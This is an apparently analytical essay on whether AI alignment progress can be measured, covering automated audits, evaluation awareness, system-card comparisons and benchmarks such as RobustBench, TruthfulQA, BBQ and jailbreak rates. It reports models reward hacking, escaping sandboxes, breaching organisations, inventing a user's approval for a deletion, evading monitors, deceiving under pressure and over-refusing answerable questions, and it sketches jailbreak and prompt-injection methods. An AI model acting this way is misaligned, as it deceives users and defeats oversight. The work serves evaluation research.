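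Version 3 of Petri, also from 2026, separates the auditor from the target so that users can modify either one. An add-on called Dish runs the target with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. Anthropic also handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders would see its results as neutral. The added flexibility and the handover are welcome, but letting users adapt the tool more freely will produce more results that can't be compared with each other, so each score needs to be reported with the version, scenarios, auditor and judge used.

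### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". They can count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

Anthropic distinguishes suspicious clues in the environment from those in the task itself. Better simulation can remove the first kind, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results. It can't remove the second kind, because the scenario depends on them. For example, a scenario may have to reveal that a model can stop its own shutdown, which will seem odd however well the auditor plays its part. Rewriting the scenarios and filtering the auditor's moves reduced stated suspicion in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, while misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most target models.

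Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tried to measure realism without relying on what the target writes. They showed a judge two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was the audit:

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge took the audit for the real one / all pairs

If the judge could not tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%. The audits tested for reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing it properly. In each, the target had to fix a bug, but one of the tests was impossible to pass and the auditor told it not to change the tests. Kissane and colleagues ran 50 audits for each set-up, ten on each of five scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge.

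Normally the auditor invents the software project that the target works on. When Kissane and colleagues let the auditor use real projects, tool definitions and instructions, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The target's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

This is only mildly reassuring. If about half the audits ended in hacking, the rates in two sets of 50 would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The judge still recognised the audit in about two-thirds of the pairs, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain it is being audited. They saw a slight rise in hacking when they made the audits more realistic for Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for hacking, but the uncertainty was large.

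Real materials helped much less when the task itself was the giveaway. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real materials raised it to 19.3%. This matters for the whole audit because people care most about the results of high-stakes scenarios.

The win rate could also stop being comparable over time, because it depends on the judge and on the real transcripts used for comparison. Judges differed greatly in how well they spotted audits, and the real transcripts in the main test were 25 of the first author's own coding sessions. If the win rate falls from one year to the next, audits might have become less realistic, or the judge might just have become better at spotting them.

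Evaluation awareness may raise or lower a model's alignment score, so nobody can correct for it simply by assuming that real behaviour is somewhat worse. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into short verbal descriptions. In some transcripts, the model took a forbidden action while the descriptions indicated that it thought its surroundings were fake. In others, it behaved well and never mentioned a test, though the descriptions indicated that it suspected one. In a simulated friendship with a dependent user that lasted many months, the model gave sound advice while the tool described the exchange as material for grading. These descriptions may be wrong, and they came from an early version of the model.

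The problem has persisted as models have improved. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model Anthropic released in November 2026 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

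### The claim of rapid progress in 2025

In January 2026, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made the best-known claim of a trend. In *Alignment is not solved*, he called automated auditing the best alignment metric available, though "very imperfect", and wrote that it showed a lot of progress within six months. According to Leike, Sonnet 4.5 (released 29 September 2025) was much more aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (22 May 2025), and Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) was more aligned still. He also wrote that models from OpenAI and Google had improved at around the same time, and that GPT-5.2 was on a par with Opus 4.5.

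Results from Petri, the public tool, support the direction of this claim. In its first release, Sonnet 4.5 scored half as high as previous Claude models for cooperating with misuse. In the second, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored best of the models tested. Within each release, older and newer models took the same version of the test, so changes to the test can't explain either result. However, both results come from the same company, and they don't show how large the improvement would be in real use.

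Leike also considered whether evaluation awareness could explain the gains. Anthropic had found and removed a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and the finished model was both less suspicious and less misaligned. If the model had been hiding bad behaviour because it suspected a test, reducing that suspicion should have made the scores worse. This argument is good but not conclusive, because other parts of the training may have changed too. Leike also said he could not speak for other developers' models.

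Six months and three release dates are a short basis for a trend, and the starting point was probably unrepresentative. Leike describes the models of early 2025 as unusually troublesome. Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and several of the resulting models cheated on tests or lied. He was worried enough to write an internal memo about it. Part of the later fall in misalignment scores may therefore be a recovery from problems the new training caused. A fast recovery need not continue at the same speed, and the mixed rankings of 2026 fit this explanation better than they fit a steady decline.

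The audit also helped to produce the improvement it measured, since Leike says it has guided Anthropic's work on reducing misalignment. For example, when models sabotaged or blackmailed people in simulated workplaces, his team made training data aimed at that behaviour, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate was essentially zero. Anthropic keeps the audit's tools, prompts and detailed scenarios out of training to limit the risk that models learn the audit itself. But researchers who train against the problems an audit finds are still optimising for the audit, as described earlier for sparse autoencoder designs. A near-zero score shows that the training worked on scenarios of that kind, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour in kinds of scenario the audit doesn't include.

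Leike worries more about the future than about the data. He thinks alignment is currently in "easy mode" because people can still understand what models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that researchers can't inspect or fully trust. He also reported little progress on training models for fuzzy tasks, where it is hard to tell whether an answer is right.

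A commenter below the post objected that automated research lacks the protection that human science gets from independent groups making different mistakes. If one model or a few closely related models do all the research, their errors will coincide and no one will catch them. The comment was about AI research in general, but it applies closely to the audit. In September 2026 the auditors, the judge and the targets were all Claude models, so the audit could miss misconduct that Claude models don't recognise as such. Using judges from several developers, as Petri does, reduces this risk, although those judges may also share some blind spots.

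### A better audit score and a higher risk rating

In July 2026 Opus 5 had the best audit result of any Anthropic model so far. In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing a series of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency had reported in July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

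The two results are compatible because the audit compares average behaviour across thousands of invented situations, whereas the rating covers the chance of a disaster from Anthropic's models as a group. The models named in the report did not include Opus 5. Anthropic also said it raised the rating because it had become less certain, and that its arguments probably still supported a lower one. Forecasters would be wrong to read the higher rating as a measured deterioration or the July score as a measured fall in risk.

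But the incidents did expose a gap in the audit. Models sometimes look for holes in their sandbox when a task is impossible without breaking out of it, and Anthropic now lists impossible tasks among the audit's blind spots, along with very long tasks, several AI systems working together and languages other than English. Anthropic has since added scenarios and metrics about escaping from sandboxes. These improve the audit, but they also mean that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Because a developer adds such scenarios where it has just learned that its models do badly, the overall score can get worse in the next card even if the models' behavior hasn't.

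Rare behaviour is hard to catch with any list of scenarios. If a model does something terrible in one session out of 10,000, there is only about a one-in-three chance of seeing it even once in 4,100 sessions. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the September assessment, and it criticised the list of blind spots, among other things, for leaving out the thin coverage of rare but serious behaviour. Anthropic answered that no feasible number of sessions would be enough to describe such behaviour well. Monitoring of real use can detect rarer behaviour. It found the new model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs examined, in one case by making up a quotation in which the user approved a deletion.

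The rating is no better as a progress metric, because it has a few verbal levels and no published score at which one becomes the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept it at "low" in late September, and so did Anthropic's statement about the November models, which Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. In his review, thezvi tentatively agreed with "low" but criticized how Anthropic argues for it, with each card listing what has changed since the previous risk report. He fears that reviewers will dismiss every change as marginal and keep accepting an argument after it has stopped being credible. Comparing each model's audit results with the previous model's carries a similar risk, because five "slight regressions" in a row could add up to a large one.

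### Narrower tests with clearer comparisons

Some smaller tests in the same cards make better series than the audit. For the November release Anthropic put five models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

| Model | Release | Share of scenarios |
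|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 3.1% |

The 0.2-point gap between the last two models is within the roughly 1.2 points that chance alone could produce. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance. It came soon after Anthropic discovered that some of its training tasks rewarded models for guessing passwords. Anthropic temporarily removed about half of its computer-use tasks and added others that discourage such behaviour. The drop is therefore probably a real improvement in something Anthropic had set out to fix. It doesn't show that other kinds of misconduct also fell, and the model with the lowest rate is also the one that most often suspects it is being tested.

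Anthropic has a slightly longer record of how often models misreported their own work during training. On tasks that all the models shared, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6, between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. This is closer to a proper series than anything in the audit, because the same judge model graded every entry, the tasks were the same and the rates are printed, but it spans only about seven months.

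The shared tasks can miss misbehavior that occurs on other tasks. A related measure tracks how often a model used or looked for credentials it should not have. The classifier flagged no such episodes for Mythos 5.1 on a fixed set of older tasks, but it flagged 0.43% of episodes across the model's full mix of training tasks. Both figures come from one model and one classifier.

The card also compares models on LinuxArena, a test in which they try to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitoring model. Against the same kind of monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had replaced its monitor with a stronger one since April. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 15% of attempts against the old monitor, while Mythos 5.1 succeeded against the new one in 22% of attempts with its reasoning switched off and 13.9% with it on. Forecasters should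 not mix the two comparisons in one chart, because the first measures how the models' ability to evade monitoring is changing and the second measures how well the company's defences are keeping up.

Scores on two tests with similar names can also move in opposite directions. On the audit, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than its predecessors and, for instance, made fewer false claims to have finished a task. On MASK, a fixed set of prompts that checks whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure, it was less honest than any Claude model since Mythos Preview. When instructed to claim that the moon landing was faked, it recognised the claim as false but often went along because it judged the harm to be low. The results differed because the audit mostly measures deception that nobody requested, while MASK measures deception on request.

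Fixed tests like MASK measure the same thing for each new model, but they can become too easy to show further differences. Anthropic has dropped CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce software vulnerabilities, because models had saturated it. It classed the latest result from a test of whether models can run covert influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because of saturation.

### Reading two system cards side by side

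Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are, not which models behave better. A reader who wants to know whether a newer model is better aligned than an older one can work through two cards in this order:

1. Look for the older model in the newer card's charts. If it is there, use that comparison and ignore the score in the older card.
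2. If it isn't, list the scenarios, sessions, dimensions, tools, auditor and judge for both cards. Any difference is a break, and most pairs of cards will have several. Someone could still run both models through one version of Petri, provided the older model is available.
3. Check whether each score belongs to the model alone or to the product. Fable 5.1 with its safeguards measured slightly worse than the bare model, because the safeguards pass some requests to older models that answer what the new one would have refused. Anthropic measured this on about 720 scenarios instead of the full set.
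4. Compare the definitions of the dimensions, not their names.
5. Read the error bars and the range of the axis before deciding that one model is ahead.
6. Find out whether the two models faced the same conditions. An outside tester caught Fable 5.1 reading files beyond its sandbox and later found that Fable 5 had done so too. Opus 5 has no such incident on its record, but the tester ran it only after closing the hole.
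7. See how often each model suspected a test, in its written reasoning and in any examination of its activations. If the newer model is more suspicious, a better score is weaker evidence.
8. Turn to what happened outside the audit, such as monitoring of real use, reports from outside testers and incidents. If the developer has added scenarios in response to one of these, treat the dimensions they affect as new series that begin with that card.

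## Searching for a long and consistent record

The longest comparable series in Anthropic's system cards covers about seven months. Other fields have kept some measures for years, and several of these bear on AI safety. A forecaster needs a measure with several years of comparable values, room for improvement and a link to alignment. METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, meets the first two requirements fairly well, but it measures capability rather than alignment.

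### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

The best-documented candidate is the robust accuracy of image classifiers on CIFAR-10. This is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Good classifiers label nearly all of its 10,000 test images correctly. But someone who knows a classifier's parameters can compute a change to an image, usually too small for people to notice, that makes the classifier mislabel it. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after the worst change this small.

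The size of the change has a fixed limit. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each of them by at most 8. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. On a scale from 0 to 1 the limit is 8/255, or about 3%:

robust accuracy = share of test images x for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with all entries between −8/255 and 8/255

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label and δ is the change. An image contains 3,072 colour values, so nobody can check every combination. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers instead run an attack and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may miss changes that would fool the classifier. If a weak attack fools a classifier on 3,000 of the 10,000 images and a stronger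 one fools it on 5,000, the measured robust accuracy drops from 70% to 50% although the classifier is the same.

### How AutoAttack re-scored earlier defences

Before 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually chose and tuned the attack themselves. Most used projected gradient descent, which works out how to change the image to increase the classifier's error, takes a small step in that direction, trims the total change to the allowed limit and repeats. Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that this attack can fail when a classifier's output scores are very large, because the computed direction rounds to zero. A classifier could therefore look robust only because its scores were large. Dividing all the scores by a constant leaves every decision unchanged but lets the attack work again.

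Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack. Two are improved versions of gradient descent that adjust their own step size. Another looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the last searches at random without using gradients. The model counts as fooled on an image if any of the four succeeds. One defence with a reported accuracy of 52.4% had accuracies of 40%, 32%, 79% and 20% under the four attacks separately, and 18.5% under all four together.

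They ran the package on 49 published models and got a lower figure than the original paper reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. A 2018 model by Madry and colleagues, which was trained on attacked images, fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. A 2019 defence by Zhang and Xu fell from 68.7% to 36.45%, and one by Pang and colleagues fell from 31.4% to zero.

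Re-scoring changes the trend as well as the level. The Zhang and Xu defence was almost 22 points better than the 2018 model on the reported figures, but worse under AutoAttack. No model on the public record passed 68.7% under AutoAttack until 2023, so a forecaster who relied on the original papers would have dated this result four years too early.

### The record from 2018 to 2024

RobustBench turned these re-scored results into a public list that anyone can add to. Croce and colleagues run the standard evaluation themselves instead of accepting the submitted figure. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation procedure on each input, because these tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust. They also invite other researchers to design attacks against particular models, and publish the lowest accuracy any attack has produced.

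The table gives the best model for each year. The 2018 value comes from an early copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, and the others come from the list that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues distribute with the *RobustBench* software.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
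| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| 2025 to May 2026 | No models listed | No models listed |

The record rose by about 22 points between 2018 and 2020, then by about 8 over the next four years. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a score near 74% is about 0.4 points, so chance cannot explain the overall rise, though it could explain some of the gaps between neighbouring entries. Researchers may have lost interest in the problem or stopped submitting models after 2024, so the lack of later entries does not mean that progress stopped.

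The definition and the attack stayed the same, but the training resources changed. The model that set the 2019 record used images from outside CIFAR-10's training set, while the best 2019 model without them reached 53.08%. Later record holders added millions of computer-generated images. The series therefore shows the best published results, not what one technique achieved with fixed training resources.

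A fixed attack can also become a target for optimisation. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds a filtering step to a classifier that has already been trained. In her or his 2026 survey of the leaderboard's models the highest AutoAttack score belongs to it:

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a figure of 75.28%, but RobustBench lists the same model at 73.10%, just below the 73.71% of the ordinary model with the same architecture. A smaller MeanSparse model, announced as a record at 72.08%, is listed at 68.94%, below the 71.07% of the model it modified. Since RobustBench publishes the lowest figure from any attack, someone probably designed an attack that got around the filter. The apparent gains disappear on RobustBench's figures, so the reliability of the series depends on how hard people try to attack its newest entries.

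The main score also leaves out the accuracy that robust classifiers lose on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 96 of the leaderboard's robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found the robust ones 7.6 points less accurate on these images, on average. More than half of the comparisons lacked an exact design match, but the gap was about the same, 7.9 points, for those that had one. The table gives some reassurance about the trend, since the record holders' accuracy on unaltered images rose along with their robustness.

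The test is also too hard to be very informative about ordinary models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack pushes nearly all models without special training below 10% accuracy, so the study used weaker attacks.

### A projected ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger models and more data would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, then fitted an equation to the results:

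L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is a loss that combines errors on ordinary and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. Bartoldson and colleagues also let E and B depend on the quality of the generated images. Even with perfect images and unlimited computing power, their equation gives a robust accuracy of only about 90%.

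They used the fitted equations to choose the network size and the amount of data for the model that set the 2024 record of 73.71%. Another of their models beat the previous record holder by about 1 point with the same training compute and less than a third of the parameters, so part of the earlier slow progress came from inefficient training. But they estimate that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as the record model needed.

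To find out where the ceiling comes from, the team examined the 2,629 test images on which their best model failed under attack. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label them. By the team's criteria, 727 were invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like something else. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 test images correctly, the team estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the projected ceiling.

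The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Three researchers are a small sample, and the images had been altered to fool a network rather than people. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks misled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. If that holds here, attacks on a better network would produce more invalid images, and the 90% figure for people would fall. The projection also assumes that the family of networks and the general training method stay the same.

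Even so, the invalid images affect how to read the series. RobustBench uses 8/255 because changes of that size are supposed to leave the true label intact, but on hundreds of images they apparently do not. If 90% is the real maximum, the record can rise by about 16 more points instead of 26. Without the invalid images, the best model scores 79.49% and people score about 96.46%. A forecaster could not plot 79.49% as the next point after 73.71%, because both scores are for the same model.

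### What an image record can tell us about language models

Robust accuracy meets the requirements for a series better than any other measure considered here, but it is only weakly connected to alignment. An image of a horse has a known correct label, while people disagree about what a language model should do in many situations. The limit of 8/255 has no counterpart in text, where changing one word can change what a request means. A model can also deceive a user or exceed its instructions without anyone attacking it. Even for images, Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient".

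The record is more useful as a precedent, because it shows how fast researchers made progress on one safety problem when they had an exact definition, a test that was easy to run and a public ranking. Six years of work and thousands of papers raised the score on a small, simple dataset by 30 points, but more than a quarter of the images were still vulnerable. Bartoldson and colleagues take this as a worrying sign for larger models. One precedent is weak evidence, though, and developers of language models can add safeguards outside the model, such as filters and monitoring, which this test does not measure.

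### One interpretability task across a decade of models

Interpretability has a record of similar length, but it comes from a single study. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether single units had become easier to understand as models and datasets grew. They compared nine image models, from GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, to recent designs such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers.

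For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly, and then had to choose which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The examples were natural photographs in one version of the task and synthetic images, computed to activate the unit as strongly or as weakly as possible, in the other. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

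With natural examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs did slightly worse. The models' accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. With synthetic examples, one model trained to resist attacks did significantly better than its ordinary counterpart, though natural photographs still helped people more.

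Retesting old models with one protocol removes most of the breaks described earlier. The participants came from the same pool, saw the same kind of task and were scored by the same rule, so differences in scores cannot come from changes in the test. Retesting also gives a forecaster data on a decade of models without waiting ten years. This works only if someone has kept the old models, which is easier for published image classifiers than for commercial language models that developers have withdrawn.

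The study measures progress in models, not in interpretability methods. Zimmermann and colleagues gave every model the same two kinds of explanation, so the flat result shows that newer models did not become easier to explain with those tools. To measure progress in methods, researchers would have to test explanation methods from different years on GoogLeNet alone. The task was also easy because it used the most extreme images, and performance fell sharply when the researchers made it harder. A score of 80% therefore does not mean that people understood four-fifths of what a unit does.

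### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is closer to alignment because it tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced it in 2021 with 817 questions, including one about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, apparently because they had learned popular misconceptions better.

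The starting point of the series is biased. Lin and colleagues chose more than half of the questions by testing candidates on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently answered correctly. They did not filter the questions against later models in this way, so part of any rise from GPT-3 to its successors may reflect how they chose the questions.

Several scores also share the name. In the original main task, a model writes an answer and people judge whether it is true. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the researchers also recorded whether answers were informative. To avoid the cost of human judges, they trained a version of GPT-3 to judge the answers. OpenAI has since withdrawn that generation of models, so later users have had to use another judge.

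The multiple-choice versions need no judge. MC1 offers one true answer and several false ones, and the model gets a point if it gives the true answer the highest probability. MC2 can include several true answers, and the score is the share of probability that goes to them:

MC2 = probability of the true answers / probability of all the listed answers

Suppose a model gives two true answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and two false answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. If MC1 lists only the first true answer, the model scores 0 because a false answer has a higher probability. On MC2 it scores 50%, the true answers' share of the total probability. A reader who does not know which version a report used cannot tell whether a higher score means a better model.

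In early 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that the multiple-choice questions contain shortcuts. A simple set of rules could reach 79.6% accuracy using only the answer choices. For instance, if several false answers are variations on one myth, the true answer stands out. A model could therefore score well without having the relevant knowledge or any tendency to tell the truth.

Evans and colleagues responded in January 2025 with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Guessing scores 50% on this version and less than half that on MC1, so equal scores on the two don't mean the same thing. They reported that most models perform similarly on the old and new versions, and considered earlier results still valid. This suggests the models they tested had not relied much on the shortcuts, but scores from models trained later could still depend on them.

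### Safety scores that follow capability

Scores on the multiple-choice versions may also rise without any change in a model's honesty, because a model that knows more facts can reject more myths. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a general test for this problem in *Safetywashing*. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

They start with a table of many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. Each model's value on it is its capability score. They then compare the models' order on capability with their order on a safety benchmark:

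capabilities correlation = rank correlation between capability scores and safety scores

The result is 100% if the two orders are the same, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. If two orders of five models differ only by a swap of the top two, the result is 90%.

Ren and colleagues compared 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. One component captured 70.8% of the variation, so a single number summarises these models' capability fairly well. They then looked at two tests that people often use to measure alignment with human preferences. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 conversations. In Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer.

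| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By this measure, MT-Bench behaves like another capability test, and Chatbot Arena comes close. Ren and colleagues treat anything under 40% as low. They warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that returned random numbers would also have a low correlation.

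The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 26 models. If the models were independent, the 95% range would be roughly 58% to 90% for MT-Bench and 31% to 81% for Chatbot Arena. Many of the models belong to the same families, so the uncertainty is larger. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the relationship may have changed as developers adopted new training methods, although Desai and colleagues' 2026 results for BBQ suggest that the problem has persisted.

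If a more knowledgeable model repeats fewer medical myths, its users are better off, even if the improvement comes only from capability. A forecaster who only wants to know how often future models will repeat myths can use the score as it stands. But a score that improves because of capability adds little to a forecast based on the capability trend, and it is not evidence of whether safety research is working. Greater capability can also make other risks worse, for instance by making a model more useful to a criminal.

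A high correlation between honesty scores and capability across models at one time also doesn't prove that safety research had no effect between two dates. Suppose five models score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 on an honesty test, in the same order as their capability. A new training method then adds 15 points to each score. The correlation is 100% before and after, although every model has become more honest.

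A better check compares models of equal capability from different years. If models with a given capability score typically got 60% on an honesty test in 2024, and a new model with the same capability score gets 72%, capability cannot account for the 12-point difference. Such comparisons are possible because developers regularly release small models that match the largest ones of a year or two earlier. Researchers would have to run both models on the same version of each test.

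### BBQ

Developers have reported results on BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, for many models, so it is a natural place to look for a series. Parrish and colleagues published it in 2021. Each question describes two people from different social groups, and the model must choose between them or answer that it cannot tell. In the ambiguous version the text gives no basis for a choice, so "cannot tell" is correct, while the other version adds a sentence that gives the answer.

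Reports usually give an accuracy and a bias score. For ambiguous questions the bias score is:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / all answers that name a person − 1)

Suppose a model answers "cannot tell" on 90 of 100 ambiguous questions and names a person on the other 10, choosing the stereotype eight times. Its bias score is 0.1 × (1.6 − 1), or 6%. Another model names a person on 50 of the questions and chooses the stereotype 28 times. Its score is 0.5 × (1.12 − 1), also 6%. A reader who sees only the bias score cannot tell whether a developer's model rarely guesses but is strongly biased when it does, or guesses often with only a slight bias.

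Recent Claude models have bias scores close to zero, which leaves almost no room for improvement, but their accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 88% to 81% and then 72% across versions up to Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 got one of these questions wrong, it had almost always said that the text didn't give the answer, although it did. Anthropic regards this as excessive caution, not bias.

Accuracy on BBQ might therefore fall because a model has become more cautious, or rise because it reasons better, as Desai and colleagues' results suggest. The questions have been public since 2021 and mostly concern stereotypes in the United States. The benchmark is still useful for detecting a serious regression, but its bias score has too little room left to show further progress.

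### Performance gap recovered

Another candidate addresses a central worry in alignment research, which is how people can supervise models that are more capable than they are. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a strong model on the weak model's labels, which contain mistakes, and asked how much of its ability it showed. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

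PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct labels, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A PGR of 0% means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Burns and colleagues recovered nearly 80% of the gap on some language tasks by adding a training term that let the strong model rely on its own confident answers. Results were much poorer for predicting which answers people prefer.

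The formula has stayed simple, but every score in it can change. Suppose a newer strong model reaches 77% with weak labels and 95% with correct ones, while the weak model still scores 60%. The PGR falls to 17/35, or 49%, although the newer model does better under weak supervision. The PGR also becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the weak model scores 88% and the strong one could reach 90% with correct labels, a half-point error in the strong model's score with weak labels moves the PGR by 25 points.

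A usable series would test training methods from different years on the same tasks and the same two models. Even then, researchers could calculate PGR only for tasks with known correct labels, while the problem it is a proxy for involves tasks where people cannot tell which labels are correct. A strong model may also imitate human errors more closely than it imitates a weak model's errors. PGR is among the measures here most clearly related to alignment, but its record is short and its values are seldom comparable.

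### Jailbreak success rates

Developers and outside testers often report how frequently a jailbreak gets a model to comply with a harmful request:

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts

The definition of attack success rate looks as stable as that of robust accuracy, but it doesn't specify what the attacker may do. An early jailbreak might have asked the model to play a character without rules. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues automated the search for strings that make models comply. Later attackers filled long prompts with examples of compliance or used one language model to persuade another. A developer can train a model to resist known attacks, so the success rate of last year's attacks may fall to zero while new methods still work.

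An attack's reported success rate depends as much on the number of attempts as on the method. If an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Two reports could therefore correctly give success rates of 1% and 87% for the same attack on the same model. In 2024 John Hughes and colleagues got past GPT-4o's refusals on 89% of the requests in their test by trying up to 10,000 random variations of each request.

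Fixing the number of attempts at least makes models comparable within one test. Anthropic has done this for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads while working. When the models were using a computer with safeguards switched on, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded in 57% of cases against Opus 4.8, compared with 14.3% against Opus 4.7. Yet Anthropic found Opus 4.8 better than Opus 4.7 on most of its alignment measures.

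The definition of success also varies. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others count only answers that would help someone do harm. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, showed that some jailbreaks that stop a model from refusing also make its answers vague or wrong. Switching to a stricter judge would therefore lower the measured success rate even if the model hadn't changed.

HarmBench, also from 2024, ran one set of attacks on many models, a step towards what AutoAttack did for images. A lasting series would need two lines. The first would use a fixed set of attacks to show how well developers had dealt with known problems. The second would use the strongest attack available at each date, run on both old and new models, to show whether defenders were gaining on attackers. Testers can draw the second line with RobustBench because anyone can still download its old models,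 but they can't do so for commercial models that have been withdrawn.

### Verdicts

| Measure | Years and comparable points | Definition | Room left | Relation to alignment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 2018–2024, seven yearly values re-scored with the same standard attack | Fixed, with a few invalid images | About 16 points, if the ceiling is 90% | Weak | The best series, mainly useful as a precedent |
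| Zimmermann and colleagues' human task | Nine models spanning almost a decade, all tested in one study | Fixed | Large, especially on harder versions | Indirect, since it covers single units in image models | A sound comparison of models, not of interpretability methods |
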